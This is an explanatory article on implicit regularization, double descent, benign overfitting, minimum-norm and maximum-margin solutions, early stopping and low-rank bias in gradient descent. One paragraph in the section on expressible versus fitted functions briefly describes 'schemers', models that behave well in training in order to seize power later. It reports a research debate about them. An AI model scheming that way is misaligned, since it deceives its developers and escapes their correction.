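# Implicit Regularization, Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Overparameterized Networks

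## More parameters than data: why the training set alone does not fix what a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Many networks are overparameterized, meaning they have far more parameters than they need to match the examples. Such a network can fit its training data exactly in more than one way, and two exact fits may give different outputs for any input outside that data. Overparameterized networks often predict well, and larger ones often do better than smaller ones, although statisticians long expected such models to predict badly.

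Research on implicit regularization studies how the training procedure may favour some exact fits over others without any penalty written into its objective. Related work studies double descent, a second fall in test error as models grow, and benign overfitting, in which a model fits even wrong labels exactly and still predicts nearly as well as possible.

### Weights and the functions they compute

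A network with one middle ("hidden") layer can sort small images into ten classes, using their pixel values as inputs. Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each output of the network is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values, and the largest of the ten gives the predicted class. The width of a network is the number of units in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers. With *d* inputs, *H* hidden units and *k* outputs, this network has *H*(*d* + *k*) weights.

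The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on the training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how to change each weight to lower the loss, then moves all the weights a small step in that direction. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent, estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. A number called the seed determines the weights' random starting values and the order of the data, so two runs on identical data can end at different weights if their seeds differ.

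Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training, and it estimates the error rate on new data from the same source. A network generalizes when its test error is also low.

Different weights can compute the same function. If someone doubles every weight going into a hidden ReLU unit and halves every weight coming out, the output stays the same for every input. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes nothing either. This matters because gradient descent adjusts the weights, whereas test error depends only on the function. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) stresses that the architecture determines how weights map to functions, and that a simple preference among weights can become a complicated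 preference among functions.

### The classical expectation

Suppose we want to fit a curve to ten noisy measurements. A straight line has two coefficients and will probably miss most of the points. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, and exactly one such curve passes through all ten points. It reproduces the noise along with the pattern, and it can swing wildly between the points.

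At degree ten the single exact fit becomes an infinite family. Call the degree-nine curve *p*(*x*) and the positions of the points *x*₁ to *x*₁₀. Then every curve of the form

*p*(*x*) + *c* (*x* − *x*₁)(*x* − *x*₂) ⋯ (*x* − *x*₁₀)

also passes through all ten points, whatever the value of *c*, because the added term is zero at each of them. At any new position the term is not zero, so some choice of *c* sends the curve through any height at all. The ten points, taken alone, say nothing about the eleventh.

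Examples like this support the textbook picture in which test error is U-shaped in model size. Models that are too small miss the pattern and models that are too large fit the noise, so the modeller looks for the "sweet spot" in between, as Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) call it in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They quote a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". For neural networks, the expectation goes back at least to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues, which claimed that as a network grows, its bias falls (its average prediction gets closer to the truth) while its variance rises (its predictions depend more on the particular training sample). Neal (2019) re-examined that paper in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*.

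There is a theorem behind the intuition. Let a model be able to compute |*H*| different functions, and train it on *m* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of those functions satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln |*H*| + ln(2/δ)) / 2*m* ].

The more functions the model can compute, the weaker the guarantee. When a model can compute infinitely many functions, theorists replace ln |*H*| with other measures of capacity, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the model can label in every possible way. For ordinary networks, the VC dimension grows roughly with the number of weights.

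*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that the theorem gives no guarantee for large models but does not imply that they will fail. Predicting failure was an extra step, though a natural one given the polynomials.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a standard network can memorize. They took the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, which left no relationship between image and label to learn. They trained several architectures on the real and the random labels, with the same training settings and without the usual explicit regularizers (methods for reducing overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights).

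| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

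The first two networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole image. All four networks memorized the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, then scored about 10% on the test images, the same as guessing. Training took only modestly longer than on real labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels. The same network, trained on the true labels without regularizers, classified 59.8% of test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

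In the real-label columns, four networks fit the same 50,000 images without a single error, but their test accuracy ranges from about 51% to 86%, so perfect training accuracy does not determine how well a network performs on new images.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that memorization needs surprisingly few weights. For any *n* distinct data points with *d* input values each, a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can output any chosen number at every point. The first *d* weights project the points onto a line so that no two coincide. Each of the *n* hidden units has a threshold just below one of the projected points, so one more unit switches on at each point along the line. The *n* output weights are then set in order, with the first making the output correct at the first point and each later one correcting the error that remains at the next point. For the CIFAR-10 images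 as Zhang and colleagues cropped them, *n* is 50,000 and *d* is 2,352, so about 102,000 weights are enough. Their smallest network had almost twelve times as many.

If each of the small Inception network's weights takes 32 bits, the square-root term in the classical bound comes to about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not limit the network's error.

Gradient descent can reach the absurd functions that a network can represent, though on real labels it ends up at other functions. The random-label result rules out the simple form of the claim that training can reach only a small, well-behaved set of functions, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain. If that claim were true, training error would be a good guide to true error for every function in the set. Random labels force true error up to chance, so training error would also have been high, but it was close to zero.

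Later work makes the result look less specific to neural networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows the same behaviour in a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that assigns probabilities directly to functions. It fits CIFAR-10 with no training error even when some labels have been altered, and its test accuracy declines steadily as the altered share grows, much as Zhang and colleagues had seen in their networks. Wilson concludes that these results do not require a new theory of generalization. However, a recent review by Min, MacDonald and Vidal, *On the Convergence, Implicit Bias, and Edge of Stability of Gradient Descent*, still treats the good performance of overparameterized networks without regularization as a puzzle.

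### Test error that keeps falling with width

Experiments with random labels show that a network large enough to memorize its training data can still generalize, but they do not show what happens as such a network gets even larger. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) had already examined this question. The study trained networks with one hidden layer on 50,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits and on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, all shrunk to 100 pixels. It used no explicit regularization and varied only the number of hidden units.

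On the digits, 32 units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as the network grew beyond that size, and it did not rise even after the weights outnumbered the training examples. By the classical account, the extra units could only hurt generalization, because they could not improve the fit to the training data.

The 32-unit network has only 3,520 weights for its 50,000 images. Real digits follow regular patterns, so a network can fit them exactly with far fewer parameters than examples. Comparing the two numbers therefore gives only a rough idea of how large a network must be to fit the data exactly.

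Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks did better only because they could better represent the true relationship between image and label. They trained a tiny network, with 4 hidden units for the digits and 16 for CIFAR-10, and relabelled all the data to match its outputs. A small network could then represent the true relationship perfectly, so a larger one had no advantage in representing it. In these runs, which used only 2,000 training images, test error still fell as width increased beyond the point where the network fit the training data exactly. They then made 5% of the labels random to try to provoke overfitting, but found no significant amount.

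Their tentative explanation was that optimization favored solutions of low "complexity", perhaps meaning small weights, and that extra units made even less complex solutions available. Srebro's later lectures, written up by Gerbelot and colleagues, develop the idea. On this view, we should study an infinitely wide network whose complexity is limited by something other than its size. A finite network approximates this infinite one, so adding units improves the approximation without loosening any constraint.

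Neal lists several studies from 2016 to 2019 in which other groups also found that wider networks generalized better, and in his own measurements bias and variance both fell as width grew. Test error does not always fall smoothly with size. Belkin and colleagues found that it can peak near the size at which an exact fit to the training data first becomes possible, then fall again, a pattern they named double descent.

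### What a network can express, what fits, and what training returns

These experiments are easier to interpret if we distinguish three things: the set of functions that an architecture can express under some setting of its weights, the subset of those functions that fit the training data exactly, and the one function that a particular training run, with its optimizer and seed, returns.

Widening a network may enlarge the set of functions it can express but never shrinks it, because the wider network can copy the narrower one by setting the extra units' outgoing weights to zero. For the same reason, the set of functions that fit the training data exactly never shrinks. This doesn't determine which function training returns. The loss doesn't determine which exact fit training returns either, because at zero training error the objective "no longer distinguishes among the solutions" (Zhao, 2026,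 *From Approximation to Emergence*), so the choice must depend on something else.

When many polynomials fit the data exactly, the result depends on the rule for choosing among them. Suppose the ten points lie on a straight line and any degree up to 1,000 is allowed. A procedure that returns the exact fit of lowest degree gives the straight line, just as it would with a limit of 10. A procedure that picks an exact fit haphazardly could return almost any curve through the points. Both procedures choose from the same set of curves. In Wilson's working example, a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that gets heavier for higher powers, fits simple data with a simple curve and can still fit pure noise perfectly. Wilson wrote that penalty in by hand, so the example proves that a huge model can fit simple data with a simple curve, but leaves open whether an ordinary network has any comparable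 built-in preference for simple fits.

Adding parameters can make the learned function smoother. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with two models, one with 40 randomly generated features and one with 4,000, each time choosing the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. The larger model produced a visibly smoother curve. Wilson argues that something similar happens in neural networks, where extra parameters enlarge the set of solutions but also strengthen the preference for simple ones. He calls the reason for this an open question.

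The earlier bound can be adapted to allow for this. One can give each function *h* a weight *P*(*h*) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to 1, and replace ln |*H*| by ln(1/*P*(*h*)) and ln(2/δ) by ln(1/δ). The bound then depends on the weight of the returned function instead of the total number of functions. Wilson relies on bounds of this kind and gives more weight to functions with short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues are wary of calling such functions "simple", because the length of a description depends on the language it uses, and they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function, as such, to good prediction. The two positions are compatible. The bound is valid for any weights fixed in advance, but it guarantees little unless training tends to return functions that were given large weights.

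Researchers also disagree about whether most exact fits generalize well. Neyshabur and colleagues wrote in 2014 that for large networks the vast majority of exact fits "would horribly overfit", which makes the optimizer's bias toward good fits essential. Wilson holds that bad fits occupy much less volume in weight space than good ones, so even a random search would usually find a good one. Neyshabur and colleagues did not measure the proportion, and "most" can mean different things depending on whether one counts functions or measures volume in weight space.

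The training set may also fail to fix a system's goals, which matters for AI safety. Developers train a system on examples of the behaviour they want, but systems with quite different goals might behave identically on all of those examples, much as different curves pass through the same ten points. A schemer, for example, is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later for its own goals. One argument for expecting schemers starts from how many such models would fit the data. A larger model can express more functions, and so presumably more goals, including unwanted ones. Researchers disagree about whether this makes training more likely to produce a model with unwanted goals, less likely, or neither.

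## How gradient descent chooses one exact fit in a linear model

In a linear model, we can calculate exactly which fit gradient descent returns. The model multiplies each number in the input (each feature) by a weight and adds up the results, written *w*·*x* for weights *w* and input *x*. When there are more weights than training examples, infinitely many choices of weights usually fit the examples exactly. The one gradient descent reaches depends on the loss, the starting weights and how long training goes on.

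### Squared loss leads to the fit nearest the start

Take *n* training inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors. One step of gradient descent with step size η is then

*w* ← *w* + η [ (*y*₁ − *w*·*x*₁) *x*₁ + … + (*y*ₙ − *w*·*x*ₙ) *x*ₙ ].

Each round bracket is a number, the current error on one example, so a step only adds a multiple of each training input to the weights. After any number of steps, the weights equal the starting weights *w*₀ plus a combination of the training inputs. The set of all such combinations is the span of the inputs.

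If a direction *v* is at right angles to every training input, moving the weights along *v* changes no training prediction, because *v*·*x*ᵢ = 0 for every example. The loss is therefore flat along *v*, and gradient descent never moves the weights in that direction. The final weights have the same component along *v* as the starting weights.

This is enough to find the end point. Stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix *X* and the labels in a column *y*, so that an exact fit means *Xw* = *y*. Write the final weights as *w*₀ + *X*ᵀ*a*, where *a* lists how much of each input training has added. If no input is a combination of the others, we can solve for *a*:

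*Xw*₀ + *XX*ᵀ*a* = *y*, so *a* = (*XX*ᵀ)⁻¹(*y* − *Xw*₀),

and therefore

*w* = *w*₀ + *X*⁺(*y* − *Xw*₀), where *X*⁺ = *X*ᵀ(*XX*ᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix *X*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *X*. The formula adds to *w*₀ the smallest correction that removes the initial errors, *y* − *Xw*₀. It is the smallest because any other exact fit differs from this one by some nonzero *v* with *Xv* = 0. That *v* is at right angles to the correction, so by Pythagoras the other fit is further from *w*₀. Gradient descent therefore ends at the exact fit closest to where it began. If it began at zero, this is the minimum-norm solution *X*⁺*y*, the exact fit whose weights have the smallest Euclidean length.

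Sutherland (2024), who gives this proof in the lecture notes *Implicit Regularization and Margins*, points out that it assumes little about the algorithm. Any method whose steps combine past gradients must end at the same solution if it reaches an exact fit. This includes gradient descent with momentum and stochastic gradient descent. The result also holds for other losses, provided that the loss on an example approaches zero only as the prediction approaches the label.

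Sutherland (2023) shows in earlier notes, *Implicit Regularization*, that gradient descent converges whenever the step size η is below 2 divided by the square of the largest singular value of *X* (the largest factor by which *X* can stretch a vector). Convergence is then fast, because each step cuts the remaining distance to the end point by at least a fixed proportion.

### One data point, two starting points

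Suppose the training set is a single example, the input (2, 1) with label 5. The exact fits are all the weights with 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 5, which form a line in the plane.

Suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 0) with step size 0.1. The prediction is 0, the error is 5, and the first step adds 0.1 × 5 × (2, 1) = (1, 0.5). This raises the prediction to 2.5 and halves the error, so the next step adds half as much, (0.5, 0.25). The error keeps halving and the weights approach (2, 1).

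If gradient descent starts at (−1, 2) instead, the prediction is again 0, since −2 + 2 = 0. The error is therefore again 5, every step is the same as before, and the weights end at (1, 3).

Both results fit the training example and predict 10 for the input (4, 2), which points in the same direction as the training input. For the new input (0, 1), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 3. The training data determine the component of the weights along (2, 1) but don't affect the component along (−1, 2), which stays at its initial value. If the weights start at *c* times (−1, 2), the prediction for the new input is 1 + 2*c*, which can be any number depending on *c*.

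If the two starting weights are random, as a network's are, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the prediction at (0, 1) has mean 1 and variance 0.8. All of that variance comes from the starting weights rather than from noise in the label, and further training on the same example will not remove it.

Zhang (2019) found the same kind of error in neural networks in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*. The proof concerns very wide networks in the lazy regime, where the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. In regression, these networks end at the exact fit nearest their initial weights, and a random nonzero initial output increases their test error. Zhang also proposed an initialization that eliminates this error. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, Jin and Montúfar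 (2020) study wide networks with one hidden layer and a single input number. They describe training as fitting the data by adding as little curvature as possible to the initial function, with the curvature weighted in a way that depends on the initialization.

### More features, more fits, a smaller solution

Adding a third feature changes the training input to (2, 1, 2), and the label is still 5. The exact fits now satisfy 2*w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*w*₃ = 5, which is a plane instead of a line. The plane contains the old line, where *w*₃ = 0, as well as new exact fits.

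From zero, gradient descent ends at 5/9 of (2, 1, 2), or about (1.11, 0.56, 1.11).

| | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| Training input | (2, 1) | (2, 1, 2) |
| Set of exact fits | a line | a plane |
| Fit reached from zero | (2, 1) | (1.11, 0.56, 1.11) |
| Norm of that fit | 2.24 | 1.67 |

The norm falls because the model can spread the fit over three weights, and several small weights have a smaller Euclidean length than a few large ones that fit the same data.

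Adding features while keeping the old ones cannot increase the norm of the selected fit. The old minimum-norm solution, with a weight of zero on every new feature, still fits the data and has the same norm, so the new minimum can't be larger. The norm stays the same only in special cases, such as when the new features are all zero on every training example.

This is the simplest sense in which a model with more capacity can produce a more constrained result. Extra parameters enlarge the set of exact fits, but the rule for choosing among them stays the same, so the chosen fit can have a smaller norm. Belkin and colleagues regard a fit with a smaller norm as simpler, and they use this argument to explain why their larger models predicted better.

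The argument doesn't prove that the larger model will predict better, because it concerns only the length of the weight vector, which depends on the units of the features. Suppose we multiply the second of two features by 10, so that the training input (2, 1) becomes (2, 10). The model can still compute the same functions, since dividing the second weight by 10 undoes the change. Yet gradient descent from zero now relies mostly on the second feature, because a small weight on it has a large effect on the prediction. For the input that used to be (0, 1), it predicts about 4.8 instead of 1. A preference for small weights is useful only if the features are scaled so that small weights correspond to plausible functions. Belkin and colleagues likewise say that low norm helped because smoothness suited the problems they studied. The test error of the minimum-norm solution also depends on noise,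 which is discussed under double descent.

The argument also relies on starting at zero. With *d* weights and *n* independent examples, there are *d* − *n* independent directions in which gradient descent does not change the weights. If each starting weight is random with mean zero and variance τ², the part of the weights in those directions has an expected squared length of (*d* − *n*)τ². In the example, the third feature raises *d* − *n* from one to two, which doubles this expected squared length. Adding the feature therefore shrinks the part of the solution that comes from the data but enlarges the part that comes from the random start. Whether the larger model is more constrained thus depends on how small the starting weights are.

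### Logistic loss leads to the largest margin

Classifiers usually use a different loss, the logistic loss, which changes the role of the starting point. Let each label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the model predict the sign of *w*·*x*. The loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−*y w*·*x*)), which falls toward zero as the score *w*·*x* grows in the correct direction, but never reaches it. If some weights classify every training example correctly, then doubling them always lowers the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum for gradient descent to reach, and the weights grow without bound.

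The predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights, not their length, so the question is which direction they converge to. The data must be separable, meaning some weights classify every training example correctly. If the inputs are linearly independent, the training set is separable whatever its labels, which is why an overparameterized linear classifier can memorize even random labels.

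Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) answered the question in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They proved that on any separable data set, from any starting weights and with a small enough step size, the weights after *t* steps are

*w*(*t*) = *ŵ* log *t* + ρ(*t*).

Here *ŵ* is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in the correct direction. It defines the maximum-margin separator, the linear classifier whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. The remainder ρ(*t*) stays bounded for almost all data sets and grows no faster than log log *t* for the rest. In both cases *ŵ* log *t* grows faster than the remainder, so the direction of the weights converges to that of *ŵ*.

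This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. Once the scores are large, an example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−score). For inputs of equal length, an example with a score of 10 contributes about 150 times as much as one with a score of 15. If the weights double in length, the scores become 20 and 30, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. In the long run, only the examples nearest the boundary have any effect, and the weights end up pointing along a positive combination of those examples. Only the maximum-margin separator points along a positive combination of its own nearest examples, so the weights converge to its direction.

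The same reasoning explains why the weights grow only logarithmically. The gradient shrinks exponentially as the weights get longer, so their growth slows drastically. If a length *g* grows at the rate e^(−*g*), then *g* grows like log *t*. The training loss falls like 1/*t*, but the gap between the current direction and the maximum-margin direction usually shrinks only like 1/log *t*. Halving that gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Vardi (2022) notes in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that getting within γ of the limit takes a number of steps exponential in 1/γ.

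For the single example from before, now with the label +1, the gradient of the logistic loss is a multiple of the input, as it is for squared loss. A run that starts at (−1, 2) therefore always has weights of the form (−1, 2) + *a*(2, 1). The starting part never disappears with either loss, but with logistic loss *a* grows without limit, so the starting part becomes a smaller and smaller share of the weights.

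This can take a very long time. A run from zero gives the new input (1, −1) the score *a*, which is positive after the first step. A run from (−1, 2) gives it *a* − 3, which is negative until *a* passes 3. With a step size of 0.1, that takes about 6.5 million steps, by which time the training loss has fallen to about 0.0000003. Almost anyone would stop training before then, and would have two classifiers with perfect training accuracy that disagree about (1, −1). For an input at right angles to the maximum-margin direction, such as (1, −2), the score from the second run stays at −5 however long training continues. The starting point can therefore affect the trained classifier even though, by the theorem, it does not affect the limiting direction.

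Adding features has the same effect here as with squared loss. It can never lower the maximum margin, because setting the new weights to zero recovers the old separator. In the example, the third feature raises the margin from 2.24 to 3.

Soudry and colleagues concluded from the slow convergence that it can be worth continuing to train long after the training error reaches zero. They illustrated this in 2017 with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, although the theorem itself is about linear models. Between passes 400 and 4,000 through the data, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory predicts this combination because, as the weights grow, the model becomes more confident about every image, including the ones it gets wrong, and the logistic loss penalizes confident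 mistakes heavily.

Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that training for much less time than it takes to approach the maximum-margin separator already gives a large margin on most of the examples, which is enough to guarantee good generalization. Convergence to that separator depends on the optimizer. In a simple example from Soudry and colleagues, the popular optimizer Adam fit the data perfectly but did not converge to the maximum-margin separator.

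### Stopping early works much like a penalty on the weights

So far we have assumed that training continues until the fit is exact, or indefinitely. Stopping earlier selects the weights differently, and researchers used it for neural networks as early as 1989. It closely resembles ridge regression, an older statistical method that minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the squared norm of the weights.

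To compare gradient descent with ridge regression, we can split the weights into components along the eigenvectors of *X*ᵀ*X*/*n*. Each eigenvector's eigenvalue *s* measures how much the training inputs vary in that direction. Suppose gradient descent starts from zero and takes steps small enough that we can treat training time *t* as continuous. By time *t*, it has brought each component to a fraction 1 − e^(−*ts*) of its final value. Ridge regression with penalty λ brings it to a fraction *s*/(*s* + λ) of the same value. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) matches the two methods by setting λ = 1/*t*. For *t* = 10 and λ = 0.1, the fractions are as follows.

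| Variation *s* along the direction | Gradient descent stopped at *t* = 10 | Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 90.9% |
| 0.1 | 63.2% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Gradient descent with early stopping and ridge regression both fit strong patterns in the inputs more fully than weak ones, where a little noise in the labels can cause a large change in the weights. Shorter training acts like a larger ridge penalty.

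Ali and colleagues proved that, at every stopping time, the expected squared distance between the early-stopped weights and the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge weights. This error splits into two parts in each direction. One part comes from not fully fitting the true pattern, and it is never larger for gradient descent than for ridge regression, because e^(−*ts*) is at most 1/(1 + *ts*). The other part comes from fitting noise. The fraction that gradient descent fits is at most 1.2985 times the ridge fraction, so this part is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. In their 2018 simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the lowest error of gradient descent was within 0.4% of that of ridge regression.

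They could prove the bound on prediction error for new inputs only on average, over true weights that are equally likely to point in any direction. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved a bound that holds on every problem where the true relationship is linear plus noise, given some technical conditions on the inputs and the strength of the signal. The excess error of gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time is at most a constant times that of ridge regression, and on some of these problems it is far smaller. In one family of problems, the excess error of ridge regression falls no faster than *n*^(−0.80) as the number of examples *n* grows, even with the best penalty, while gradient descent achieves *n*^(−0.89). Going by the first row of the table, this may be because ridge regression keeps shrinking the strong patterns that the data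 establish clearly, whereas gradient descent has almost completely fitted them by the time it stops. Wu and colleagues also constructed problems on which a single pass of stochastic gradient descent does much better than gradient descent.

Early stopping and ridge regression treat the starting point differently. The ridge objective has exactly one minimum, so in the two-feature example, fully minimizing it gives the same multiple of (2, 1) whether training starts from (0, 0) or (−1, 2). The ridge penalty shrinks the weights to zero in the direction that the data don't constrain. Early stopping leaves the weights in that direction at their starting value, so it resembles a penalty on the distance from the starting weights and agrees with ridge regression only if training starts at zero.

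For logistic loss there is no such exact formula, but an inequality does similar work. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, also by Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), uses the fact that if training starts at zero with a small enough step size η, then for every possible weight vector *u*,

loss(*w*ₜ) + ‖*w*ₜ − *u*‖² / 2η*t* ≤ loss(*u*) + ‖*u*‖² / 2η*t*.

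The right-hand side is the loss of *u* plus a ridge penalty that weakens as training goes on. The training loss after *t* steps is therefore no higher than the minimum of this penalized objective. It follows that the weight vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the ridge solution, and that the angle between the two vectors is at most 45 degrees. These bounds are loose, but they hold for any smooth convex loss at every stopping time.

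The same work shows when stopping early is better than fitting the data exactly. The labels are partly random, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, but the model has enough features to fit every training label. If training continues indefinitely, the loss on new data goes to infinity, and the model's predicted probabilities stay wrong however many examples it has. With the right stopping time, these probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. For one class of problems, every exact fit, including the maximum-margin separator, needs exponentially many examples to approach the best possible error rate, whereas early stopping needs only polynomially many.

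The right stopping time in these theorems depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice, so a developer would have to estimate it from held-out data. Even so, the theorems are a reason to qualify the advice to keep training after the training error reaches zero. Soudry and colleagues had good reason to expect a larger margin to reduce mistakes on many data sets, but when labels are noisy, the classifier with the largest margin may depend heavily on the noise.

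## What gradient descent favours in deep networks, and how the optimizer changes it

In a deep network, the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, so the output is not a linear function of the weights and the proofs for linear models no longer apply. A weaker version of the margin result still holds for classifiers. In regression, training a linear model minimizes the Euclidean norm. Researchers hoped to find a norm that training minimizes in deep networks too, but they found cases where it minimizes none.

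### The margin rises but need not reach its maximum

Most of the theory of deep classifiers concerns homogeneous networks. Multiplying every weight in such a network by a positive number *c* multiplies its output by *c*^*L* for some fixed *L*. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with *L* equal to the number of layers. For example, doubling all the weights of a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms multiplies every output by eight and changes no predicted class.

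As in a linear classifier, only the direction of the weights affects the predicted class, so a fair measure of the margin must correct for their length. Let θ be the vector of all the weights, *f*(θ; *x*) the network's output on input *x*, and *y* the label, which is +1 or −1. The normalized margin is the smallest value of *y f*(θ; *x*) on any training example, divided by ‖θ‖^*L*.

In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) studied training with the logistic loss and others with an exponential tail. They proved that once the network classifies every training example correctly, the weights grow without bound, the loss goes to zero, and a smoothed version of the normalized margin never falls. When the loss is the sum of e^(−score) over the examples, the smoothed version is log(1/loss)/‖θ‖^*L*. It is close to the true normalized margin because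 the examples with the lowest scores dominate the loss.

The proof splits each movement of the weights into a part that lengthens them and a part that turns them. Lengthening alone does not change the normalized margin, and Lyu and Li showed that any turning raises the smoothed margin. The margin has an upper limit, so its rise must level off and the turning must diminish. They concluded that any direction the weights settle on is a stationary point (a "KKT point") of the problem of finding the shortest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes infinitely small steps.

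In 2019 experiments with convolutional networks on MNIST, the normalized margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 passes through the data. Increasing the step size as the loss fell made the margin rise several times faster and drove the training loss below 10^(−800). Networks with bias terms behaved the same way, although the theorem does not cover them.

At a stationary point, no small change to the weights improves the objective to first order. In a linear classifier, only the maximum-margin separator meets this condition. A deep network can have other stationary points, and *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) showed that gradient descent can end at one of them.

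Their example has two training inputs, (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both labelled +1, and a network with two hidden ReLU units. Suppose that one unit starts out active on both inputs, with a positive outgoing weight, and the other is active on neither. The inactive unit doesn't affect the training loss, so its gradient is zero and its weights never change. The active unit has to fit both inputs alone. Because they point in nearly opposite directions, it ends up using only their small shared second coordinate. When the network is scaled so that both scores equal 1, the active unit has incoming weights (0, 2) and outgoing weight 2, and the squared length of all the weights together is 8. With one unit for each input, a squared length of 3.88 would be enough. Gradient descent therefore ends with a normalized margin of 0.125, although 0.258 is possible.

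If the units' initial directions are random, about 0.6% of runs start this way. Moving the inputs closer to exact opposites can make the shortfall arbitrarily large, but it also makes the bad start rarer. Vardi and colleagues note that in practice gradient descent often ends with no idle units, but they also found a failure with four ReLU units that all have nonzero weights. By contrast, fully connected networks without ReLUs reach the maximum margin at any depth.

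Widening a network never lowers its best possible margin, just as adding features never lowers that of a linear classifier. But these examples show that gradient descent may stop short of the best margin in a ReLU network, so the margin it reaches could fall as the network widens, even while the best one rises. Extra units would probably help in the example above, but only because more random draws make it more likely that some unit starts active on just one of the inputs.

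### Low rank instead of low norm

For regression, the standard test case is matrix completion. Given some entries of a matrix, such as a table of viewers' ratings of films, the task is to fill in the rest. The known entries are the training set and the missing ones are the test set. We write the matrix as a product *W*₂*W*₁, which is a two-layer network without ReLUs, and run gradient descent on the entries of both factors. If the factors are large enough, the product can be any matrix, so it can fit the known entries with any values in place of the missing ones.

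A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure these amounts. Its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. A ratings table has low rank if a few underlying tastes explain it. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, and minimizing it is a well-known way to find low-rank matrices.

Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, ran gradient descent on 50 × 50 matrix factorization problems. It recovered a rank-2 matrix from 300 measurements when the initial weights were tiny and the steps small, even though nothing in the objective encouraged low rank. The solutions had nearly the smallest nuclear norm of any exact fit. They conjectured that gradient descent always finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm as the step size and initial weights approach zero,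 and proved it for measurement matrices that commute (give the same product in either order).

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, pointed out that when plenty of entries are known, the fit with the smallest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank, so experiments cannot show which of the two gradient descent favours. They therefore tried to complete 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and 10 from fewer entries. Gradient descent reached fits with a higher nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a continuous version of rank, and these predicted the missing entries better than the fit with the smallest nuclear norm. The effect was stronger in products of three or four matrices.

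Depth can lead gradient descent to low-rank solutions because it makes large singular values grow faster than small ones. In a product of *N* matrices, each singular value σ changes at a rate proportional to σ^(2−2/*N*) times the derivative of the loss with respect to σ. If that derivative is the same for two singular values, 0.1 and 0.001, they change at the same speed with a single matrix. With two matrices the larger changes 100 times as fast, and with three about 460 times as fast. A few singular values therefore grow early while the others barely change, and if those few can fit the data, training ends before the others have grown. The result has low rank even though this process doesn't explicitly minimize the sum of the singular values.

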